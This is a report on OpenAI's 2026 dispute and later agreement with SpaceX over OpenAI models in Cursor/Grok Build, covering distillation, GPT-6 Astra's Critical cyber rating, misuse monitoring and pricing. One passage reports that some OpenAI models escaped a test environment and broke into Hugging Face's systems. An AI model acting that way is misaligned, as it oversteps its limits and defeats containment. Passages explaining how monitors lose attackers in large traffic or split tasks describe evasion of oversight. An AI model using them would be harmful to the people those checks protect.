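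Hiding the model's reasoning is another protection, but distillers have tried to extract that reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes one such campaign, which the company first saw in early July. The operators manipulated their interactions with the models rather than breaking into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI published new defences on 20 November. In its internal tests, such attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

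That is a drop from more than half of all attempts to 1 in 500 for the attacks OpenAI tried, but new attacks may succeed more often. The protection also covers only the hidden reasoning. A coding tool still has to receive the visible plans, tool calls and edits to do its job.

Some researchers want to make the visible output less useful for training. *Antidistillation is Cheap* proposes changing the style of the answers, on the theory that students learn largely from style. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* proposes a method for cases where customers can see probabilities, which alters them so that they carry less information about the prompt beyond what the correct answer gives. In the checkout example, if "tax" is correct, the student would learn less from the split between "fee" and "discount". In the paper's experiments, this made distillation significantly less effective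 without making the answers less accurate.

*DistillGuard*, however, tested defences that change a model's output and found them generally insufficient to prevent distillation. Code may be especially hard to protect, because a model maker can vary the comments and explanations in an answer but can't distort the edit itself without breaking the customer's program.

Watermarks and fingerprints are patterns that a model maker can look for in a suspect model. They can help show that someone trained on the output of the maker's models, but they do not stop anyone from doing so.

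These technical measures are poorly suited to OpenAI's problem with Cursor. Monitoring works best when the distiller has to behave oddly, such as by opening thousands of false accounts or sending prompts that no ordinary user would write. Cursor was a known customer with enormous real traffic. If its owner had decided to copy the answers as they arrived, OpenAI would have seen the same requests as before. The nearest comparison is probably the trade in other people's chatbot conversations, which Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers harder to stop than direct attacks.

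With a customer like this, limits on what it may keep are more useful. The October terms for Grok include such limits. SpaceXSI promises to delete business customers' prompts and answers within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and safety reasons. For customers who choose "zero data retention", the deadline is one hour after the request. A model maker could ask the company behind a coding tool for a similar promise about its model's answers. If that company deleted them within an hour, it would have little left to train on.

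Someone still has to check that the deletion happens, and an audit could do this by comparing the toolmaker's storage and the student's training data with what the contract allows. OpenAI's standard business contract does not let OpenAI inspect a customer's records, though a custom contract could. The terms for Grok come closer, since both sides must cooperate in an investigation after a suspected breach and provide relevant logs or access on reasonable request. Even then, the investigator depends on the other company to hand over complete records.

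### Did OpenAI's answers in Cursor help train Grok?

No public evidence shows that they did. Musk's testimony in April was about xAI's own use of OpenAI's models, and it came more than three months before SpaceX owned Cursor. In the reported exchange, neither he nor Savitt mentioned Cursor. OpenAI had the most reason to make such an accusation, but it did not make one in August.

Cursor's part in training Grok 4.5 is the closest thing to a clue. Cursor knew from its work on Composer how to turn developers' sessions into training material. But a session can supply plenty of useful data other than OpenAI's answers, such as the developer's request, the original code and the version the developer kept. Many sessions ran on Claude, Grok or Composer instead. If Truell's figure of 5% is right, OpenAI's models accounted for only a small part of the traffic.

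The lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because outsiders would have trouble finding any. SpaceX holds both the tool's logs and the records of what Grok was trained on, and it has published neither.

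## Why did OpenAI's Astra model make the decision harder?

Astra was the first model that OpenAI thought might be able to break into well-protected computer systems on its own. If OpenAI supplied Astra to Cursor, OpenAI would have to rely partly on SpaceX to catch customers who used the model for such attacks. This is probably what OpenAI meant in its August notice by "a new level of accountability", since the notice linked to an earlier post about Astra's hacking abilities.

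OpenAI published that post, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), on 7 August. Internal tests over the previous few days had shown large advances in coding and cybersecurity. The night before the post, OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out rating Astra "Critical", the top level in its risk rules. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High".

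### What "Critical" means

The rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI wrote them to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

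- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help. Hardened systems have extra defences, and security researchers call such attacks zero-day exploits.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, because it could do serious damage before release. The 2025 rules also required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

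OpenAI paused only the internal Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements. It wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, that it had "defined and started implementing" stricter requirements over the preceding weeks. It is debatable whether these met the standard that the rules call for, and OpenAI was judging its own compliance. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide.

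### What the tests found

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it published detailed results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). These four tests compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 compiled programs function without their source code (up to four attempts) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
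| Sandbox Bench | Break into 22 pieces of software similar to those OpenAI uses internally | 10 | 1 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware (226 challenges) | 86 | 34 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks with many steps (10 challenges, solved at least once) | 9 | 6 |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI warned that this score may be inflated because Astra may have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

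In longer trials, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools. They supervised it for safety but offered no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break through the protections of a browser version that lacked some of the public release's defences, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. Starting from an ordinary user's account, it also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

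The evidence for the Critical rating is strong but incomplete. The first condition requires success against many hardened systems, but these trials covered only one browser and one operating system. Irregular, the outside security lab that ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of FrontierCyber's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI seems to have leaned towards caution, which is reasonable because a model may do better with more time or better tools than it had in the tests.

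### From delay to general release

OpenAI gave notice to Cursor while Astra was delayed. In July it had disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in response. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, the same day as the Cursor notice. There is no sign that the two decisions were connected.

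OpenAI released Astra quickly after that. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the first users would be a limited set of organisations in Daybreak Access, OpenAI's programme for vetted security work. OpenAI announced wider availability the following week in *GPT‑6 Astra*. The last entry below comes from Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026).

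| Date (2026) | Stage | Who could use Astra |
|---|---|---|
| August | Development and testing | OpenAI staff and outside testers, under stricter controls |
| 3 September | Launch of GPT-6 Astra | A limited set of organisations in Daybreak Access |
| The following week | General release | Paying ChatGPT customers, Codex users and API developers |
| 17 November | Launch of GPT-6.2 Astra | Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users in ChatGPT Work and Codex, and API developers |

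At launch, OpenAI blocked advanced uses such as writing exploits in the general release of Astra, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that show a flaw is real by using it. With Daybreak Blue, the access level for vetted defenders, Astra completed 92%. Organisations must apply for such access, and individuals must verify their identity. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reported that OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra-based model for vulnerability research, on 5 November.

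An ordinary Cursor customer would presumably have received the standard version. The main danger was that someone would get around its restrictions.

With GPT-6.2, the Critical rating spread to Sol, a cheaper model than Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that both models reach that level in cybersecurity. A coding tool that offered OpenAI's latest models could no longer avoid Critical ones by leaving out Astra. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI found both models less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules, and adjusted their refusals to partly compensate.

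### Why an intermediary makes misuse harder to catch

The *Preparedness Framework* describes three ways to keep dangerous abilities from malicious users. The model can refuse to help, the company can watch for misuse and stop it, or the company can limit access to people it trusts.

Refusals work much the same whether a request comes from Codex or Cursor. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also scans conversations on its own servers. A fast classifier picks out those about hacking or biology, and a second model reads them and blocks high-risk answers.

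Stopping a persistent attacker, or deciding whom to trust, depends much more on knowing who is asking. Under managed access, developers sign up with and pay Cursor, so OpenAI's customer is Cursor. OpenAI lets such customers attach a "safety identifier" to their requests, so it can act against one end user without affecting the rest. But OpenAI says customers "can include" the identifier, and it has to trust them to give each person a single, stable one. A custom contract could require this.

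OpenAI can also read much of a session that runs on its own models, but not the work that the developer hands to Claude or Grok in the same tool. In one mode of OpenAI's API, requests carry no lasting conversation identifier, so OpenAI's monitor for agents that exceed their instructions can't join the requests into one record or pause the conversation. The toolmaker can see the session across all models, but not the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read.

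A large customer's traffic can also hide one attacker among many ordinary users. Suppose Cursor sends OpenAI a million requests a day, 50 of them from an attacker, and OpenAI's filter wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand. Even if the filter catches all 50 of the attacker's requests, it also raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in 20 alarms are real. If the attacker sent the same 50 requests from a direct account, the filter would flag nearly every request from that account. OpenAI could see most of this pattern in Cursor's traffic if each request carried a reliable user identifier.

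Attackers can also split a job into steps that look harmless and spread them across sessions and accounts. OpenAI includes this tactic in its threat planning for Astra.

### One suspicious request on three routes

Suppose a developer opens the source code of a widely used file-transfer program and asks the agent to find a flaw in it and write an attack that takes over a server. The developer could be a security tester with the server owner's permission, or a criminal. On any route, Astra may refuse or OpenAI's filters may block the answer. The routes differ in what happens when the developer rewords the request and keeps trying.

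In Codex, OpenAI has the developer's account and can look for a pattern in its activity. It can make Astra's refusals stricter for that account, ask the developer to apply for trusted access, or suspend the account.

With managed access, the same requests arrive under Cursor's account. If Cursor supplies an identifier for the developer, OpenAI can restrict that developer and ask Cursor to investigate. Without an identifier, OpenAI can ask Cursor to find the developer, or it can restrict Cursor's whole account, which would cut off every developer who relies on Cursor for OpenAI's models. Only Cursor can close the developer's Cursor account, and it is better placed than OpenAI to notice if a banned developer signs up again.

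When developers use their own OpenAI keys in Cursor, OpenAI again has an account for each developer and can suspend it without affecting anyone else. This is nearly as good for enforcement as Codex, although the requests still pass through Cursor's software, and OpenAI would trace requests made with a stolen key to the wrong person.

A legitimate security tester might still prefer Codex to Cursor. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that ChatGPT and Codex users may get a chance to review an action that OpenAI's safeguards have flagged. If the task runs through the API, as it would in Cursor on either route, it stops.

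### Misuse by customers and copying by the owner

In its notice, OpenAI raised concerns that Cursor's customers might misuse Astra and that SpaceX might train Grok on Astra's answers, a technique called distillation.

SpaceX's purchase did not in itself make Cursor's customers more dangerous. The monitoring problem was also not unique to Cursor, since OpenAI offers the safety identifier because other API customers serve many end users too. OpenAI released Astra through the API within about a week of launch, so it evidently thought the problem was manageable with partners it trusted.

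The purchase changed which company OpenAI would have to trust. Cursor's staff have to supply accurate identifiers, answer questions quickly and ban offenders, and after 14 August they worked for SpaceX. SpaceX has its own reasons to keep criminals off its product. But OpenAI had written that it did not trust SpaceX to follow OpenAI's terms, and OpenAI's safeguards against misuse would have depended partly on SpaceX doing so.

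The link between ownership and copying is more direct, because the maker of Grok now owned the tool that received OpenAI's answers. Astra's cyber safeguards don't prevent copying, because even the answer to a harmless request, such as fixing a sales tax test, is useful for training a competing model. OpenAI also handles copying and misuse separately. Mowshowitz lists the distillation safeguards in GPT-6.2 apart from the safeguards against misuse.

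The remedies can conflict. If a toolmaker quickly deletes OpenAI's answers to rule out copying, it has few records to give investigators who discover an attack a week later. A contract could require the toolmaker to keep account details and flagged sessions and delete the rest.

Astra's hacking abilities can't explain everything OpenAI withheld. On 22 September OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It rated both High in cybersecurity, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, and gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors. OpenAI's August notice had already ruled them out for Cursor, along with all other future models. OpenAI may not have known in August how it would rate them, but it could have limited the ban to models rated Critical, so distrust of Cursor's new owner better explains the broader ban.

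## What did the December agreement change, and why was it reached?

The agreement of 2 December cancelled OpenAI's plan to withdraw its models from Grok Build. It also gave Grok Build the GPT-6 models that OpenAI had withheld since August, and tightened the rules on what SpaceX may do with OpenAI's models and their answers. Neither company has published the contract, and they have explained it publicly in only a sentence or two. They most likely reached the agreement because they found protections OpenAI could accept and OpenAI already had good commercial reasons to stay.

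### What happened on 12 November

OpenAI extended the shutoff deadline when it arrived, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). Dunya News' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, calls the extension temporary. OpenAI announced no new end date.

OpenAI's August post, which the company kept updating, is the closest thing to a first-hand record. On 2 December, Pearl concluded from the post that OpenAI "appears to have kept delaying the pulling of the plug". That wording suggests several postponements, while Constantin and Dunya News describe only one.

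The extension had no end date, a small sign that by 12 November OpenAI probably expected a deal. If it had still meant to leave, it would have left when the original deadline came, and if it had wanted to keep up the pressure, it would have set a new deadline a week or two away. If its right to cancel was about to expire, as the dates suggest, OpenAI would also have wanted SpaceX to agree that the extension preserved that right. Otherwise, it could have been bound to the old contract.

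### What the companies announced

On 2 December, Grok Build announced on X that it now carried the entire GPT-6 family, including Astra and Sol 6.2, and said it was "committed to supporting a variety of third-party models". A few minutes later, OpenAI posted on X that the agreement was "good news for builders" and that the two companies had made "important technical progress" that would allow it to keep its models in the tool.

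OpenAI also updated its August post to say that the agreement "will expand access to Astra models to more developers and businesses". It apparently left its original complaint about Musk's companies on the page, since Pearl quoted from it the same evening.

| Subject | What the companies announced | What they have not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Models | OpenAI's existing models stay, and Grok Build adds the GPT-6 family | Whether SpaceX will get future models, and how soon after release |
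| Protections | Stronger limits on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs | The limits themselves, and whether OpenAI may audit SpaceX |
| Technical work | "Important technical progress" by both teams | What the teams built or changed |
| Money | Nothing | Prices, minimum purchases and any one-off payment |
| Duration and exit | Nothing | How long the agreement lasts and how either side can end it |

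The easiest change to measure is access to new models. Grok Build's managed customers got GPT-6 Astra about 12 weeks after OpenAI released it to API developers in the second week of September. They had also missed the releases of GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September and the 6.2 models in November. The agreement closed that gap in a day, but customers could fall behind again with OpenAI's next release if the contract covers only the GPT-6 family.

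The protections are harder to judge because nobody outside the two companies knows what they are. They could be as weak as a sentence repeating OpenAI's standard ban on training competing models, or as strong as a system that deletes each answer within an hour and lets OpenAI check the logs. Dunya News adds that the deal came alongside improvements to OpenAI's own safeguards. Those improvements depend on OpenAI alone, and it would have needed them for its other customers anyway.

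Neither announcement gives further reasons, and Dunya News and Pearl quote no executive from either company on why the deal became possible, so the causes below are inferences. A good explanation should show how OpenAI benefited from the deal and point to something that changed between August and December, since OpenAI could have kept supplying Cursor all along.

### Did new protections meet OpenAI's concern?

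This is OpenAI's own explanation, as far as it has given one. In August it wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would use its technology within its terms. The agreement is consistent with that being the real obstacle, since it sets new limits on how SpaceX uses both the models and their outputs. A rival would need those outputs for distillation.

The technical work also fits OpenAI's complaint that Musk's companies break contracts, since a longer contract would do little to solve that problem. A supplier with this worry would want measures that work even if the customer breaks its promises, or that at least let the supplier find out quickly. Engineers have to build such measures, which could explain why a deal took three months when the two sides were already talking in August.

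The choice of models also suggests that OpenAI no longer distrusted SpaceX. OpenAI supplied the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, the model whose answers would be most useful for training Grok and whose misuse worried OpenAI most. If OpenAI had still distrusted SpaceX but wanted the income, it could have renewed supply of only the older GPT-5.6 models.

Two other changes since August made Astra easier to hand over. By the December agreement, OpenAI had been selling it to API developers for almost three months, so keeping it out of one coding tool did less to keep it from criminals. On 20 November, between the extension and the agreement, OpenAI also published its new defences for hidden reasoning, although these do not cover the visible answers that Grok Build receives.

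OpenAI's announcement of stronger protections is only modest evidence for this explanation, because OpenAI would probably have announced them whatever its reasons were. After accusing SpaceX's owner of breaking contracts, it could hardly say that it had come back for the money. The contract's audit and deletion terms, which are secret, would be much better evidence.

### How much was Cursor worth to OpenAI?

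Truell said in August that OpenAI's models made up about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. The Information put Cursor's annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) at $2.7 billion in the spring. For scale, 5% of that is $135 million a year.

The real figure was probably several times higher. Maxwell Zeff of WIRED reported in September that OpenAI had valued the partnership at more than $1 billion a year, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI ends a Cursor partnership it valued at more than $1B* (2026). 凤凰网's *与马斯克断交，OpenAI失去了一家10亿美元大客户* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, says that OpenAI made this estimate in the spring, based on the partnership's performance at the time. Early in 2026, Cursor was one of OpenAI's five largest customers by revenue. All of this comes from WIRED's unnamed sources, and OpenAI declined to comment.

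The $135 million and $1 billion figures can both be right, because traffic is a poor measure of what OpenAI earned. Thibault Sottiaux, a product head at OpenAI, told Truell at the time that the number of tokens doesn't measure revenue or value, and asked him to show how he had arrived at 5%.

The main problem is that requests vary widely in price. In a hypothetical example, developers send 950 of 1,000 requests to an in-house model for quick edits, at 2 cents each, and the other 50 to an OpenAI model for long and difficult tasks, at $1 each. The quick edits cost $19 and the difficult tasks cost $50, so OpenAI receives 72% of the money for handling 5% of the requests.

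Cursor's revenue is also the wrong number to take a percentage of, because it measures what developers paid Cursor, not what Cursor paid OpenAI. A coding tool can spend a very large part of its revenue on models. The Information found that Cursor counted some of its spending on running models as a marketing expense, which made its gross margin look better. The cost of goods sold in Cursor's accounts would therefore understate what it paid companies like OpenAI.

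Timing may also explain part of the gap. OpenAI made its estimate in the spring, and Truell gave his figure at the end of August. In between, Cursor released Grok 4.5 with SpaceX, and OpenAI's share of the work could have fallen substantially. If it did, the business OpenAI stood to lose in November was smaller than the one it had valued in the spring.

### Did OpenAI come back for the sales?

Losing Cursor would have cost OpenAI a billion dollars a year, a fairly small part of its income. 凤凰网 puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at more than $40 billion in September, which would make Cursor's share about 2.5%. The rest came from a wider mix of sources than before, including subscriptions, advertising in ChatGPT and access to Codex, so the loss would probably have hurt OpenAI less than it once would have.

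The net loss would have been smaller still. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Cursor's customers account for $100 million a year of OpenAI's sales. After a shutoff, some carry on with their own keys and spend $30 million, others move to Codex and spend $20 million there, and the rest switch to Claude or Grok. OpenAI loses $50 million. For it to break even, the developers who moved to Codex would have to spend $70 million there instead of $20 million.

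The commercial argument could therefore go either way. IDC expected the withdrawal to strengthen Codex, which is a reason to stay out of Cursor. But if most developers would rather change models than tools, OpenAI loses more in Cursor than it gains in Codex. Three months after the notice, OpenAI could see from its own data how many Cursor users had signed up for Codex. A disappointing number would be a good reason to return, but OpenAI has not published it.

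OpenAI's plan to list its shares in 2027 also gives it commercial reasons both for and against the agreement. Investors would not like it if OpenAI lost one of its five largest customers shortly before the listing. But 凤凰网 points out that OpenAI wants to show them a stable business, ideally one that does not depend too much on Musk's goodwill. A large contract with SpaceX brings in revenue, but OpenAI would have to explain the risk that comes with it.

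OpenAI probably cared about reaching developers as well as about money. In August it wrote that it cared deeply about its models being "broadly available for developers", and its December update promised Astra to more developers. In the August notice, OpenAI also called the decision "incredibly tough" and wrote that developers would be most affected. The notice does not contain the admission, reported by 凤凰网, that the break could damage OpenAI's reputation with developers.

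The wish for sales doesn't by itself explain why OpenAI changed its answer from no to yes. By August, OpenAI had already valued the partnership at more than $1 billion a year, and it gave notice anyway. The wish for sales does explain why it was willing to keep talking for three months. A better price from SpaceX could have changed its answer, but neither company has disclosed the price.

### Did the threat have too little force?

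SpaceX maintained publicly that it could manage without OpenAI. Musk wrote that he couldn't care less, Truell cited his 5% figure, and Cursor already had Claude, Gemini, Composer and Grok 4.5. Constantin notes that developers who insisted on OpenAI's models could have kept using them through their own API keys, at OpenAI's standard prices. On this view, OpenAI's threat did little harm, and OpenAI backed down when SpaceX ignored it.

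If so, SpaceX should have given up little or nothing, and the evidence on this is mixed. SpaceX kept negotiating and its engineers worked with OpenAI's on the technical side, which is more than an indifferent company would do. It also accepted tighter limits on what it can do with OpenAI's outputs. But that concession may have been minor, because SpaceX lost nothing by promising not to train Grok on those outputs if it had no plans to do so.

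SpaceX also had a reason to want a deal by early December. On 30 November it renamed Cursor after its own model, and critics immediately asked whether the tool would stay neutral. Promising a free choice of models would have been awkward while OpenAI's were due to leave. Two days after the renaming, SpaceX could announce the whole GPT-6 family in Grok Build. Nobody at either company has linked the agreement to the renaming, and the timing may be a coincidence, but the agreement clearly mattered more to SpaceX that week than Musk's remark in August had suggested.

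Another possibility is that OpenAI never expected to leave and used the notice to get better terms. Its contract dated from when Cursor was an independent startup, and the change-of-control clause gave it one chance to reopen that contract. This would explain much of what happened, including the longest possible notice, the extension and a new agreement that favours OpenAI more than the old one did. It is harder to square with OpenAI's public accusation in August that Cursor's owner broke contracts, since companies that want to renegotiate don't usually begin that way. OpenAI also went without sales of its new models in Cursor for three months.

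It is difficult to tell whether OpenAI was sincerely distrustful or just bargaining hard, because either would lead it to demand stronger protections. The price would help show which. If OpenAI got tighter rules at about the old prices, it was probably worried about its outputs, but if it also got a large increase, money was a bigger motive.

### Did staying away help Anthropic?

The break could also have sent Cursor's customers to OpenAI's competitors. AInauten's *OpenAI Cut Off a Billion-Dollar Customer to Avoid Elon Musk* described an opening for Anthropic and Google to take the business OpenAI was giving up.

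Anthropic had an opening even before the shutoff date. From September, a Cursor customer on managed access could choose between Anthropic's latest models and an OpenAI model from the previous generation. Some developers who would have picked Astra must have picked Claude, and a developer who has spent three months with one model may not bother to switch back. This loss would have grown with every OpenAI release that Cursor missed, which helps explain why OpenAI was keener to settle in December than in August.

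SpaceX has figures on how developers' choice of models changed, but has not released them. If Claude's share of the work in Cursor rose sharply between September and November, this explanation would look strong. If the work went mostly to Grok and Composer, OpenAI's absence was helping SpaceX, and OpenAI would have had a different reason to return.

Like the lost sales, Anthropic's gain was foreseeable, because OpenAI knew when it gave notice that Cursor offered Claude. Both made a deal attractive, and both grew over the autumn, but OpenAI had been prepared to accept them. The protections are the most likely cause of the change, because they are the only thing the companies themselves describe as new and they address the objection OpenAI raised in August. The lost sales and Anthropic's gain would then explain why OpenAI put so much work into finding those protections. Evidence of an undisclosed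 payment from SpaceX would be most likely to overturn this judgement.

### Can the products get along if the chief executives can't?

Pearl summed up the agreement in the subheading of a Gizmodo article, "The companies' CEOs don't get along, but their AI products can." The CEOs clearly don't get along. In an August post quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Cancels Cursor Partnership Citing Distrust of Elon Musk*, Musk called OpenAI's leaders "Scam Altman and Greg Stockman".

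OpenAI credited the deal to "the teams at OpenAI and SpaceX", who reached it while the two companies' chief executives were still enemies.

But OpenAI's models worked in Cursor before the notice, during the notice period and after 12 November, and users with their own keys could have kept using them there after a shutoff. OpenAI doubted whether SpaceX would follow the rules on using the models' answers, and Pearl does not mention the stronger protections that were meant to resolve that doubt.

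Pearl also writes that OpenAI banned Cursor because "it supposedly broke the terms of its contract", which reads as if OpenAI had accused Cursor rather than Twitter and xAI.

The friendly picture also leaves out the competition. SpaceX sells Grok in the same menu as OpenAI's models, and OpenAI sells Codex to the same developers who use Grok Build. Each company now earns money from a product it is also trying to replace. Pearl does ask whether money changed hands and how much, which bears on how long this can last.

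## What does the agreement mean for people who use Grok Build?

People who pay for Grok Build can still use OpenAI's models, now including the GPT-6 models that OpenAI withheld during the autumn. But the agreement did not bring back August's prices. In October SpaceX introduced new plans that don't cover other companies' models, so new customers pay separately for every request to GPT, Claude or Gemini.

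The new plans date from 12 October, seven weeks before the renaming, according to *Cursor wird Grok Build* (Cornelißen, 2026). SpaceX sells them as the X Subscription, which combines Grok, the coding tool and the social network X. Anyone who already had a Cursor plan can keep it at the same price and with the same features.

### What changed for each feature

The middle column describes a shutoff that never happened. It follows from the instructions that OpenAI and Cursor gave users.

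| Feature | Before 28 August | If OpenAI had cut off supply | Since 2 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | OpenAI's models in the menu | OpenAI's models only with the developer's own key | OpenAI's models in the menu, including GPT-6 |
| Agents on the developer's computer | Same as chat | Same as chat | Same as chat |
| Cloud agents and automations | OpenAI's models available | Other models only | OpenAI's models presumably available |
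| Code completion | Cursor's own models | No change | No change |
| Automatic model choice | Uses the allowance for Cursor's own models | Same, without OpenAI's models | Same for individuals; teams have two more modes |
| Billing | Monthly allowance for other companies' models | OpenAI bills the developer; teams also pay Cursor a fee | Old plans keep the allowance; new plans charge list price |
| Team controls | OpenAI use runs through the team's Cursor account | OpenAI use moves to separate OpenAI accounts | OpenAI use stays in the team's account |

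Code completion was never at risk because it runs on Cursor's own models. This feature, called Tab, suggests the next piece of code as the developer types.

The Auto setting picks a model for each request. In July it shared an allowance with Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026). Individuals now get only its Cost mode, which counts every request as use of Cursor's own models, whichever model handles it. Teams can also turn on Balance and Intelligence modes, which charge the list price of the model they pick. Neither SpaceX nor OpenAI has said whether Auto will choose GPT-6.

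The menu doesn't always show which models a developer will pay for. An agent can start subagents, each of which does part of a task. Cursor's *Usage and limits* warns that a subagent can run on another company's model while the menu still shows Auto, Grok or Composer. The developer then pays that model's list price.

### What could a developer's own key have saved?

In August OpenAI told Cursor's users how to keep using its models. They could enter their own API key in Cursor for chat and for agents on their own computer, or install the Codex extension and sign in with a ChatGPT subscription or an API key. OpenAI warned that Cursor might end access before 12 November. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* added the easiest option, staying in Cursor and picking another model.

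According to Tom's Guide, an API key did not cover Tab, Auto, cloud agents, automations, the command-line tool or Cursor's own API. Losing GPT in cloud agents and automations would have hurt most, because they do long jobs while the developer is away. A team that used GPT to review code overnight would have had to move that job to Claude or Grok, or rebuild it in Codex.

It is less clear which OpenAI models users could have reached with a key. Cursor's help page *Bring your own API key* limits OpenAI keys to "standard, non-reasoning chat models", meaning models that answer without first working through the problem at length. OpenAI's best coding models do reason first, so if that limit is accurate, a key would have preserved much less access than the August coverage suggested. But a reply in the forum thread *Please describe how OpenAI keys is working* gives o3, a reasoning model, as an example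 of a model users can pay for with a key, so the help page may be out of date.

In November 2025, developers with their own keys got an error when they chose OpenAI's Codex models. The forum thread *Cursor is sending Response API requests to Chat Completion API* explains that these models needed a newer OpenAI interface, which Cursor supported only through its built-in access. The suggested fix was to switch off the key and use that built-in access, which OpenAI later planned to end.

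API keys were also awkward to use. In *Bad request error when using cursor models with openai api key enabled*, a paying customer complains that Composer and Grok would not run while an OpenAI key was on, so they had to open the settings every time they switched models. LiteLLM's *Cursor Integration* describes the same problem when a developer connects through Microsoft's Azure service.

The Codex extension would have been the better choice for someone who mainly wanted OpenAI's newest models, since its access to them never depended on the Cursor contract. But Codex uses its own harness, so the developer would have kept Cursor's editor and lost Cursor's agent for that work, along with any rules and automations the team had built around it. The extension also probably can't run in the rewritten Agents Window, which no longer relies on VS Code.

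### Which OpenAI models are available now?

Constantin reports that Grok Build offers the whole GPT-6 family alongside OpenAI's older models. Neither company has announced which plans include GPT-6, what it costs in Grok Build or where it is available.

The general rules for other companies' models give a likely answer on plans and prices. Cursor's *Models & Pricing* set them out in late November, a few days before the agreement:

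| Plan | Price per month | Use of OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | None |
| Plus | $8 | None, and no own keys |
| Premium, Super, Ultra | $30, $100, $200 | List price from the first request, out of prepaid credit |
| Teams | $30, $100 or $200 per person | List price plus $0.25 per million tokens on most models |
| Enterprise | Negotiated | Same as Teams |
| Old Pro, Pro+, Ultra | $20, $60, $200 | Monthly allowance, then pay as you go |

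The extra $0.25 is the Cursor Token Rate. It covers input, output and cached tokens. The model's maker has stored cached tokens from an earlier request and can process them more cheaply. Teams pay the rate even when they use their own keys. Models priced below $0.10 per million cached tokens are exempt, as are Grok and Composer.

The model list has been a poor guide to which models work. Cornelißen found no OpenAI models on it on 1 December, although AlternativeTo reported around the same time that access continued under the extension. Customers can test access more reliably by sending a request from their own account.

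Users may also need to check their region, because a model offered on every plan may still be unavailable in some countries. Axios reported in July that Grok 4.5 was available in Cursor on all plans but not yet in the EU. Customers who require processing in a particular region pay 10% more for eligible models. It is not known whether GPT-6 is eligible.

### What a month of agent use costs

Suppose a developer gives the agent ten tasks a day for 20 working days a month. If each task sends the model 100,000 tokens and gets 10,000 back across all its round trips, the monthly total is 20 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens.

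The developer uses GPT-5.6 Sol, since SpaceX has published no GPT-6 price for Grok Build. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* gave Sol's list price in July as $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. The example assumes that this price still holds, that the developer's own key works with Sol, that Sol is not exempt from the Token Rate, and that there are no cache discounts, taxes or regional charges.

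The model then costs 20 × $5 + 2 × $30 = $160.

| Plan | Subscription | Total with managed access | Total with own key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Pro | $20 | $160 | $180 |
| Premium | $30 | $190 | $190 |
| Teams, Premium seat | $30 | $195.50 | $195.50 |

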